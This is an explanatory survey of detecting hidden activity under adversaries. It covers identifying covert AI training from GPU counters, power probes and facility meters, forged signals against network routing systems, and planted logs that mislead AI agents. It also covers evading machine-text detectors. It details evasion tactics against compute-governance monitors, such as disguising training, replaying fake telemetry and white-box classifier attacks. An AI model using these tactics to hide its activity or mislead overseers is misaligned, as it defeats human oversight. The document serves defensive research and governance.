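Processor readings and power traces can also show what kind of work an AI chip is doing. A regulator might need them to tell training, which changes a model's weights, from inference, which runs a finished model. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A later proposal for an international agreement would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Enforcing such rules requires knowing when chips are training. Inspecting the code, data or weights would reveal this but would also expose trade secrets.

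Here the hidden cause, C, is a training run, and the effects, E, are readings such as power draw and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) considers two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and controls only the software it runs on them. A hardware operator owns the machines and controls all their software. A tenant might split a large run among several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold, and each provider would then have to recognize its part of the run.

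### Reading the chip's own counters

NVIDIA GPUs report readings on their own operation without slowing down the work. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They sampled these once a second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. Training accounted for 867 runs (421 of them disguised), inference for 352, and other work such as cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video rendering for 185.

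The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. Over the whole collection, 98.2% of the labels were correct. Windows from one run never appeared in both the training and the test data, but different runs of the same workload could be split between them, a weakness also found in several studies of malware detection from processor counters. It seems to have mattered little here, because accuracy on undisguised work still averaged 97.6% when the researchers held out one workload at a time.

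Patterns over time matter because the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other workloads. Training does a characteristic amount of arithmetic for each byte it moves to or from memory, but of the 286 difficult non-training configurations Rahman and Tajdari tried, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they devised new disguises, tested them on the current classifier, and retrained it on the disguised runs. This produced 20 families of strategies. The table shows how often a classifier recognized disguised training if it had seen only undisguised work, and how often it did so in a held-out-strategy test, where its training data included every strategy except the one it was tested on.

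| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected after training on undisguised work only | Detected in held-out-strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
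| 5 | White-box attacks | not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier always detected strategies it had trained on. On unseen strategies, its detection rate averaged 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when the two white-box families are included.

These averages weight every family equally, but an evader would choose the strategy that works best. The hardest family to detect, which mixed small fine-tuning updates with inference, had a detection rate of only 43%. Several families were variations on one idea, so the training data often included strategies similar to the "held-out" one.

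In the white-box test, the defender adapted last. The attackers studied the round-four classifier and reduced its detection rate to as low as 6%. The researchers then retrained it on the other white-box strategies before measuring the 43–87% detection rates. Nobody attacked the final classifier with knowledge of its internals, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether such an attacker can always evade detection.

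New hardware reduced the classifier's accuracy less than new disguises did. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, with each model held out in turn, the classifier was 100% accurate on undisguised work for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% accurate for the other, the B200. But it needed varied training data, and a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

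The high detection rates for training spread over several GPUs are encouraging, because the largest training runs use many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these rates to the distinctive traffic between GPUs, although none of their nine readings directly measures the fast links that carry it. Their largest tests used eight GPUs in one machine, so the result may not hold for runs that use thousands.

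### What an alarm is worth

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of power-based training detection. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% using their nine readings, including power. An alarm is therefore about 32 times as likely when training is under way as when it is not (a likelihood ratio of 98.9 / 3.06).

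More than half the windows in their test came from training, so 97.4% of the alarms were correct. Hidden training would probably be much rarer in a real data centre. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 GPUs are training. One check of every GPU would catch about 99 of them, but would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is about 303 false alarms. Only about one alarm in four would be correct:

posterior odds = (1 / 99) × 32 ≈ 1 / 3

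These rates are for the paper's 30-second test windows. The rates in a data centre would depend on the mix of work there and on how the operator combined the windows. If errors were independent between windows, an alarm that required most of an hour's 120 windows to be flagged would almost never be false.

But the errors may not be independent. If the classifier mistakes one kind of inference for training, it will keep flagging any GPU that does that work, and combining windows will not help. An average false-alarm rate of 3% could mean that the classifier flags every innocent job 3% of the time or that it flags 3% of innocent jobs constantly.

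### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evaders face a physical limit because training on a token (a word or part of a word) takes more energy than inference on it. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Evaders can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but they can't avoid it.

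Training a model uses about three times as much energy per token as running inference on it, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. An operator who trained on a million tokens could claim to have run inference on three million, and the total energy would be about the same. To disprove the claim, the verifier would need an independent count of the tokens.

The energy used per operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic uses much less energy than 32-bit. Within one 16-bit format, energy use still varied by a factor of two, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

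They then asked how much hidden work a trusted power meter would fail to rule out. Suppose an operator declares D operations and secretly runs H more. An honest operator's energy reading, E, could be as high as

E = r_max × D + O_max

where r_max is the highest plausible energy per declared operation and O_max is the highest plausible overhead, such as idle power. A cheating operator can do the declared work at the lowest cost, r_min, with the lowest overhead, O_min, and spend the difference on hidden work that costs r_hidden per operation:

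H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] / r_hidden

For declared work in the 16-bit format, r_min is 1.10 picojoules and r_max is 2.19. A hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the gap between r_min and r_max leaves enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared one. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity, and hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity could go undetected by the meter. This can exceed 100% because hidden 8-bit operations can run at twice the speed of the declared ones.

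The 116% figure is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the cheat. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating workloads with the same total energy, and the cheating one hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The 116% figure is also based on the energy used to multiply zeros, which trains nothing. Running a layer of a real language model uses about five times as much energy per operation, which lowers the limit given by the same formula to about 40%.

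Additional checks and assumptions reduce the limit to 5.9%. In one check, the verifier would rerun the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy the work uses. But this helps little unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU, because voltage rises with clock speed and changes the energy per operation. No external method for measuring clock speed is ready for use.

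Total energy therefore constrains hidden training only weakly. The classifiers' success depends more on how the readings change over time. The version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier intended for deployment even omits absolute power levels from the stage that separates training from inference.

### Fabricated and replayed readings

The results from the chip's counters depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when monitoring a cloud tenant, who has no control over the provider's monitoring software. A hardware operator could make the software return invented numbers, or replay a recording of permitted inference while the GPU trains. Either would be a hard intervention, meaning that the readings would no longer depend on the training run. Retraining the classifier can't solve this, because replayed inference readings look exactly like live ones.

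Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware would have to provide:

- **A protected path for the readings.** The monitor must get its numbers from a part of the chip that the operator's software can't alter.
- **Signed and fresh messages.** The chip signs each set of readings with a secret key stored in its hardware, so nobody can substitute readings from another machine. It also includes a new random number chosen by the verifier, which an old recording would lack.
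- **Verified monitoring software.** The chip checks the software when it starts, so the operator can't install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Current GPUs don't fully protect their telemetry from tampering. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even NVIDIA's H100 has no tamper-proof log, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, falsify or suppress its counters. Secure enclaves, which isolate software from the rest of the machine, might help, but researchers have repeatedly broken them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists other proposals, including chips that monitor memory traffic, tamper-proof enclosures and external network equipment.

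A second sensor can expose some deception. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a power meter and compared the meter's readings with the GPU's own. On undisguised work, each extra watt the GPU reported matched about one extra watt on the meter. With several of the disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. As a side effect, these disguises kept the main processor busy, which the GPU's readings did not show.

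### A probe on the power cable

An auditor's own sensor bypasses the operator's software. Unless the operator tampers with the sensor, they can change its readings only by changing the current the GPU draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 traces of disguised training.

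Their random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Its features depended only on the current's frequencies and pattern over time, not on its size. The clearest sign of training was a dip in the current during the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. The current dips because the chip spends much of this step waiting for memory.

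The next table gives the detection rates for four kinds of disguise. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across the 17 language models.

| Disguise | Detected after training on undisguised work only | Detected in held-out-strategy test |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
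| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Light fine-tuning was hardest to detect because it changes only a small share of the weights, so the optimizer update is very short. The update took up about 1% of each five-second trace and barely affected features computed over the whole trace. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that changes the label from inference to training if the current has a brief, deep dip with mostly low frequencies.

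The researchers set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the undisguised traces. When they set the threshold on some traces and tested the rule on others, it did cause extra false alarms. The figure of at least 98% is also weaker evidence than a true held-out result, because they designed the rule after finding out which strategy the classifier missed. They didn't test the rule against an evader who knew about it.

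All four disguises slowed training. On the four language models that the researchers timed, throughput was 28% to 69% lower than in ordinary training of the full model. At 69%, the same training takes more than three times as long. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but would be very expensive for a run that already occupies a large data centre for months.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster sensor makes evasion much harder than it was in Rahman and Tajdari's study. They cite 98.2% as the earlier study's average on held-out strategies, but that figure is for the whole collection, and the held-out average is 92.2%. The results for the hardest strategies, 43% and 48–88%, aren't directly comparable because only Rahman and Tajdari designed their attack with knowledge of the classifier.

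### Flagging undeclared work

A classifier trained on one set of workloads may fail on another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The version trained without disguised workloads missed every window of the best-hidden training run. The version retrained with them caught that run, but it also mistook every window of prompt processing, a common kind of inference, for training. Combining windows can't remove these false alarms, because every window is mislabelled.

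Kimpson proposes a different test, in which the operator declares all the work that the GPU will do and the verifier records the current during that work. A detector fitted only to these recordings then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training. In experiments with a small language model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows for each of five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds.

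The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of the test. The detector raised no false alarms during that half hour, when the GPU was running inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour per GPU.

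An alarm from this monitor means that the GPU did undeclared work, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Such alarms are useful under an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, since any undeclared work then justifies an inspection.

The method's alarm threshold must also be set using recordings that contain no training, but the operator controls the GPU while the verifier makes them. When training made up about 5% of these recordings, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training and raised no extra false alarms, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must ensure no training takes place during the recording and must test the monitor on training that closely resembles the declared work.

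### Metering a whole facility

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies detection with a single meter on a facility's power supply, which would require less access than clamping a probe to every GPU. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls at that pace. The pace drifts, so the paper uses a method from sonar that tracks a slowly changing frequency.

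On simulated data, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid a large share of windows, up to 73%. This disguise did not reduce tokens processed per second, but it made learning less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, training with its two forms took 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result.

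Pooling the evidence over a day caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training. An alarm was therefore about 580 times as likely on a day with such a run as on a day without training. If one facility in 100 were hiding training in this way, about 85% of alarms would be correct, compared with 25% for a single check of the GPU counters. Watching for longer would not catch every run, because the evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 best-hidden runs.

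The method may work less well in practice than in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but didn't check their model of inference against real traces. The method detects a regular rhythm in power draw, so other repetitive work can also trigger it. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out this rhythm, but the verifier could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

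### Testing a machine that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues consider a verifier who has no sensor on site and trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The verifier sends the GPU a computation and times the answer, whereas the other methods only observe the machine. A correct answer shows that something did the work, and a slow one suggests that the GPU was busy with another task.

Three of the tests use puzzles that occupy different parts of the GPU. On an H100, for example, matrix multiplication puzzles took longer while the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models caused longer delays. The puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work.

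In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters displaced enough data to cause a visible delay. This test uses little power, but it leaves the operator with much less memory for permitted work.

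None of these tests identifies training. The competing workloads in the experiments were all inference, and a permitted model that needs a lot of memory would cause the same delay as a forbidden training run. The verifier also can't tell whether the answer came from the GPU being tested or from another of the same type. Monfared and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, and describe their measurements as indicators of use that could support other evidence.

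## Forging effects to signal a cause that is absent

An attacker can also make a detector report a cause, C, that is absent, because the attacker can produce an effect, E, without producing C. In the ten-effect example, a typical clean machine shows two of the effects. If the attacker fakes six more, for a total of eight, the detector reports a 97.6% probability of infection.

A forger has more freedom than an evader because a forger has no hidden activity to keep working. Someone who can fabricate a GPU's readings to hide training could also make permitted inference look like training.

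Networks that redirect traffic automatically provide clear examples. Some apply a fixed rule and others keep running statistics, unlike the trained classifiers that detect malware. Forgery works against both because E does not cause C, whether an engineer wrote the rule or software learned it. Trained classifiers of network traffic have the same weakness, and *PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) reports that manipulating their inputs can cause outages and poor decisions as well as security violations.

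### Faking a failed network path

When a distant network path fails, routers may keep sending traffic into it for hundreds of seconds before they receive notice of the failure from other networks. *Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019) infers the failure faster, from the traffic itself. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives. Blink monitors about 64 connections to each block of destination addresses. If half of them resend packets within a short period, it infers that the path has failed and switches to another.

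Here C is the failed path, and E is the number of sampled connections that retransmit. The rule is sensible if nobody interferes. If each connection on a healthy path has an independent 2% chance of retransmitting in a given period, the chance that at least 32 of 64 do so is about 4 in 10³⁷, so only something that affects many connections at once could explain that many retransmissions. Blink infers that the path has failed, but one attacker who controls many of the connections could also cause them to retransmit.

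The attacker first has to get hostile connections into Blink's sample. Blink assigns each connection to one of 64 cells and monitors one connection per cell. When a monitored connection ends or stays silent for two seconds, Blink replaces it, and every 8.5 minutes it clears the whole sample. Ordinary connections soon finish, but an attacker can keep hostile ones active, so the hostile ones accumulate in the sample.

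Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, a paper whose authors include two of Blink's designers, calculated how quickly this happens. Let q be the hostile share of the traffic and t_R the average time that a legitimate connection stays in its cell. By time t, a cell has taken in a new connection about t / t_R times. Each of these is legitimate with probability 1 − q, and the cell stays free of hostile connections only if all of them are. The probability that the cell is hostile by time t is therefore

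p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t / t_R)

The model treats the cells as independent, so the number of hostile cells, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = (64 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(64 − k)

Its average is 64p. Meier and colleagues set q to 0.0525 and t_R to 8.37 seconds, a value they computed from recorded internet traffic to one block of addresses. The formula then gives these averages:

| Time since the sample was cleared | Probability that a cell is hostile | Average number of hostile cells |
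|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 32% | 20.5 |
| 108 s | 50% | 32 |
| 172 s | 67% | 43 |
| 200 s | 72% | 46 |
| 510 s | 96% | 62 |

About 5% of the traffic can thus take over half the sample in 108 seconds. But the paper reports averages of 172 seconds for its calculated curve and about 200 seconds for 50 simulations that ran Blink's code on an emulated network.

Meier and colleagues don't explain the difference. Waiting until success is nearly certain doesn't account for it, since by the formula the attacker has a 95% chance of holding at least 32 cells after about 140 seconds. The simulations used 105 hostile and 2,000 legitimate connections, which makes the hostile share, q, 5.0% rather than 5.25%, but this adds only about six seconds.

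The uneven spread of hostile connections across cells may account for part of the delay in the simulations. If 105 hostile connections fall into 64 cells at random, about 12 cells receive none and can never become hostile, which raises the expected time to about 150 seconds. This unevenness can't explain the calculated figure of 172 seconds, because the formula treats all cells alike. All these times are well under 8.5 minutes, so the attack is feasible whichever is right.

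Pathak, Harish and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in In-Network Fast ReRoute Systems*, later tested the attack by adding hostile connections to one-minute recordings of real traffic. In one recording, 144 hostile connections misled Blink in less than 50 seconds. That was about 1% of the number of legitimate connections, but this figure isn't comparable with Meier and colleagues' 5% because it counts every connection in the recording, including those that had already ended. A gradual build-up of hostile connections succeeded, but a sudden burst failed because few of them entered the sample.

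The attack needed fewer hostile connections when the network was already losing packets, which is consistent with the formula. If an eighth of the legitimate connections are already retransmitting, 28 hostile cells are enough instead of 32, and the expected time falls from 108 seconds to about 87.

Once Blink reroutes the traffic, the new path may be slower, or the attacker may control it and be able to intercept what passes through.

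### False quality reports and misleading packet loss

Pytheas, a system for improving services such as streaming video, collects quality reports from viewers' devices. It groups similar viewers, such as customers of the same internet provider, and makes decisions for the whole group. It uses the reports to infer the hidden cause, how well the service is performing for the group. Meier and colleagues point out that if some devices falsely report poor quality, Pytheas may lower the video quality for everyone in the group.

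A few false reports can change the system's choice when two options are close. Suppose a system of this kind compares average speeds, and viewers get 5.0 megabits per second from site A and 4.8 from site B. If a tenth of A's viewers report zero, A's average falls to 4.5 and the whole group moves to B. An attacker who can slow down some viewers' traffic could cause the same switch without any false reports. Those viewers would really get poor quality, but the system would wrongly infer that site A was at fault. If enough groups moved at once, they could overload site B.

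PCC, a method for deciding how fast to send data, tries sending slightly faster and slightly slower than the current rate, scores each trial by throughput and packet loss, and moves in the better direction. An attacker on the path can drop packets so that both trials score about the same. PCC then repeats the trials with larger changes, up to 5% either way, and never settles on the right rate. This attack hides a real difference instead of inventing a cause, but it also relies on a forged effect, packet loss that the network's capacity didn't cause.

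Meier and colleagues suggest that doing this to many connections could cause large swings in traffic at their common destination. That would require the connections to speed up and slow down together. If 1,000 equal connections each varied by 5% independently, their total would typically vary by less than 0.2%. The paper reports no experiments on PCC or Pytheas, so its evidence for these attacks is weaker than for the attack on Blink.

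### Proposed defences and later tests

Meier and colleagues propose five defences. A designer can protect the inputs, test the program for harmful responses, or restrict its decisions to those that are plausible under a model of the network. A slower supervisor outside the fast switching hardware can check those decisions. The designer can also hide or vary the decision rule, but Meier and colleagues consider this the least attractive option.

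The inputs are hard to protect. Authenticating packets would require changes to common protocols, and programmable switches lack the necessary cryptographic operations. Combining several signals helps only if the attacker can't manipulate them all. A switch could send its own test packets to confirm a failure, but waiting for the replies would lose some of the speed that makes Blink useful.

They also suggest a specific remedy for each system:

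- Blink could check the timing of retransmissions. After a real failure, this depends on how long packets normally take to travel to the destination and back on each connection, which an attacker would find hard to learn for other people's connections.
- Pytheas could look at the whole distribution of reports and treat a small group of unusually slow clients separately.
- PCC could check whether losses coincide with its experiments, and make smaller changes to its sending rate.

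Kang, Xing and colleagues later automated the testing in *Probabilistic Profiling of Stateful Data Planes for Adversarial Testing* (2021). Their tool searches a switch program for behaviour that normal traffic almost never triggers, then generates traffic that triggers it. In less than a minute, it produced 32 retransmitting connections that made Blink reroute. Rare behaviour is a good place to look for forgeries because an effect that almost never occurs by chance has a high likelihood ratio and can justify drastic action. The tool found 13 harmful inputs across the systems tested, but it missed one that a manual check found, and it doesn't produce fixes.

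A check at run time could catch attacks that testing misses. Sanghi, Kadiyala and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Data Plane Systems using Packet Execution Paths*, count how often packets take each route through a switch's program and raise an alert if the counts differ too much from normal. On NetCache, which stores popular data inside the network, the method detected an attack that made up only 10% of queries. They did not test it on Blink or against attackers who adapt to the check, and left both for future work. Blink would be a harder case because a real failure also makes its program behave unusually.

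Pathak and colleagues address this by including congestion and real failures in their model of expected traffic. They report that their method detected the attacks on Blink and on RouteScout, which chooses between paths by measuring delays.

*Performance-Driven Internet Path Selection* (2020), the RouteScout paper, argued that forgery would be hard. An attacker can fake a long delay by answering late, but can't fake a short one, because a valid answer must contain a number that the attacker doesn't know until the other side has replied. The paper concluded that an attacker could push traffic away from a path but not attract it. Consistent with this argument, Pathak and colleagues' attacks with very short delays failed. But their attacks with long delays changed RouteScout's decisions, using repeated batches that were each no larger than 2% of the legitimate connection attempts. When there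 are only two paths, pushing traffic off one sends it to the other, so an attacker can also attract traffic to a path by faking long delays on the alternative.

### Planting evidence for AI agents

AI agents that run computer systems also infer faults from logs and measurements, some of which outsiders can write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which specially written requests left misleading records that led such agents to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the records before the agents read them blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.

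The attack on Pytheas has a close parallel in software development. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library to other users. The paper suggests checking whether one source supplies most of the negative reports, much as Meier and colleagues suggest isolating outliers in Pytheas. This check would be less likely to catch an attacker who spread the reports over many accounts.

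Comparing different kinds of evidence can also help. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's logs, performance measurements and records of individual requests are consistent, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs intrusions from several kinds of record. When the attacker added false network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily volume, the system's precision fell by 8.7 percentage points, though cross-checking against other records reduced the damage.

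### The harm from false alarms

Malware that evades a detector usually leaves its victim no worse off than without the detector, but forgery can do additional harm by making an automatic system act when it otherwise would not. For example, forged signs of a failure can make Blink move traffic off a working path that a network without Blink would have kept using. A controller in an industrial plant could likewise respond to a dangerous condition that exists only in false sensor readings.

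Wang, Mittal and Rexford (2021), in *Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings*, studied both kinds of attack on six security programs for network switches. Five were open to evasion and three to what they call disruption, in which the attacker makes legitimate traffic look malicious. One of the programs, NetHCF, blocks packets with forged sender addresses by checking whether they have travelled the expected number of steps through the network. An attacker who controls a machine inside the protected network can make NetHCF record a false number for someone else's address. NetHCF then blocks the real owner and accepts the attacker's forged packets. (This corrupts the detector's reference data, so it is partly a poisoning attack.)

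To save memory, NetHCF stores one number per sender instead of one for each pair of sender and recipient. This makes the damage worse, because a false entry cuts the victim off from the entire network instead of just one machine. Pytheas spreads harm in a similar way by making decisions for groups.

The harm can also outlast the attack. Meier and colleagues cite Google's finding that people who got slower search results made fewer searches, even after the speed returned to normal.

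If people review the alarms, forgery wastes their time and can hide real attacks. Suppose a monitor raises 20 alarms a day, half of them true, and its analysts can investigate 50, so they find all ten real attacks. If a forger adds 980 alarms that look the same, the analysts can investigate only one in twenty and will find about one real attack every two days. The detector still flags all ten attacks each day, but the forger has achieved nearly the same result as evasion without disguising any attack.

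*PECR* (2026), which proposes a way to rank security weaknesses for repair, acknowledges that a valid source of data can submit enough contradictory evidence to exhaust the analysts, and that operators may postpone cases the system marks as uncertain. The paper leaves limits on how much each source can submit to future work.

Real attackers also benefit once operators stop believing the detector or switch it off. But operators can also trust a detector too much. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that fabricated signs of an intrusion can mislead analysts because the system that passes them on is usually reliable.

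A higher alarm threshold would slow forgers down. If Blink required 48 of its 64 connections to retransmit instead of 32, the formula would give an expected attack time of 215 seconds, double the original 108. But Blink would then ignore any real failure that affected fewer than three quarters of the sampled connections.

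## Detecting machine-written text, faked video and an assistant's hidden goal

Some detectors try to infer where content came from, or why someone produced it. The hidden cause, C, might be that a language model wrote an essay, that software generated a video of a face, or that a company told its chatbot to promote a product. The effects, E, are features of the words or images. Someone who wants to hide the cause can often change these features and still have the content serve its purpose.

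### The probability of each word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. People choose unlikely words more often. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model of its own and compute the average log probability of the tokens w₁ to wₙ:

E = (1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

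If a language model assigns a high average probability to the words in a text, that is evidence that a model wrote it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, trace this approach to GLTR, a 2019 tool. DetectGPT (2023) instead measures how far a text's probability falls when a few words change. Binoculars (2024) compares the predictions of two language models. This helps correct for the subject, because a passage on an unusual topic contains unlikely words whoever wrote it. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine text.

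Detection can work very well on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial services Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. A test of that size can't rule out error rates of around 1%.

### Rewording the text

Rewording removes the trace because it replaces likely words with less likely ones. Suppose that, using logarithms to base 2, a model's text averages −2 per word, as if every word had a probability of 1 in 4, and a person's text averages −3. If someone replaces one machine-written word in five with a synonym whose probability is 1 in 128, or −7, the new average is

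(4 × (−2) + (−7)) / 5 = −3

The text now scores like a person's, even before counting any effect on the probabilities of the words that follow.

Shill and Nandi measured this effect on nine detectors, with thresholds that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%. The detection rates of two trained classifiers fell less because they don't rely on token probabilities, but they had detected less than a quarter of the machine text before the substitution.

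Paraphrasing with another language model can reduce detection less, since the paraphraser also tends to choose likely words. DIPPER, a paraphraser that defeated many detectors in 2023, reduced the detection rate of Binoculars only from 74% to 68% when Shill and Nandi applied it once, while the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. The detection rate could fall while the AUROC rose because paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform, so fewer looked human but fewer also passed the strict threshold. The AUROC gain disappeared when the human texts were paraphrased too. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) also reports small losses of 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster version of DetectGPT, under a simple paraphraser.

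Paraphrasers designed for evasion are much more effective. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained one against a group of detectors. The paraphraser reduced the average detection rate of four detectors to 2.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it also worked against detectors not used in its training.

Commercial detectors have the same weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and on versions written by Gemini 3 Flash. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–2015, before such models were in use. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed less than 3% of the results and GPTZero about 15%. The researchers then ran all the AI versions through a commercial "humanizer", a service that rewrites text to evade detectors, and each detector missed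 at least 96% of the rewritten abstracts.

An evader also needs the text to keep its meaning, just as malware has to keep working. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the meaning survived. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared the output of 11 commercial humanizers with the source texts. Depending on the tool, 11% to 58% of the documents that contained numbers or names had at least one of them changed or missing. Tools that evaded detectors better did not reliably make more of these changes, so better evasion may not require accepting more errors.

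The same study raises doubts about probability-based detection of the newest models. On 38 passages that two 2026 models had rewritten from human originals, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. They tended to score the rewrites as more human than the originals. The prompt asked for abstract, heavily hedged prose, so the result may not apply to ordinary output, and the researchers don't know what caused it.

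Across a larger set of 92 passages, an open humanizer made the AI text easier for both detectors to catch but harder for Jev, a general-purpose model that Wang and colleagues asked who had produced each text. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.864, still the highest of the five detectors they tested. But at its natural threshold, Jev also flagged 24% of the human originals.

### What a flagged text proves

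A university usually wants to know whether a student did the work, but a detector can at best infer whether a model chose the words. When Gemini reworked existing abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the reworked abstracts for older papers and 80% for newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt allowed free rewriting, so these figures don't apply to grammar correction alone. But a student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may be more likely to be flagged than one who submits a fully generated essay after humanizing it.

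Someone can also make human writing look machine-written. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human texts, and a detector based on average log probability then flagged 98% of the texts. A malicious editor could use this for forgery, since readers would see no change. Removing the characters before scoring brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%. Software can't undo synonym substitutions in the same way, because it can't know which words the writer originally used.

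### Planting a trace with a secret key

A provider can also plant a watermark, a statistical pattern added using a secret key, in its model's text. According to *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text. EU rules have required labels on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026).

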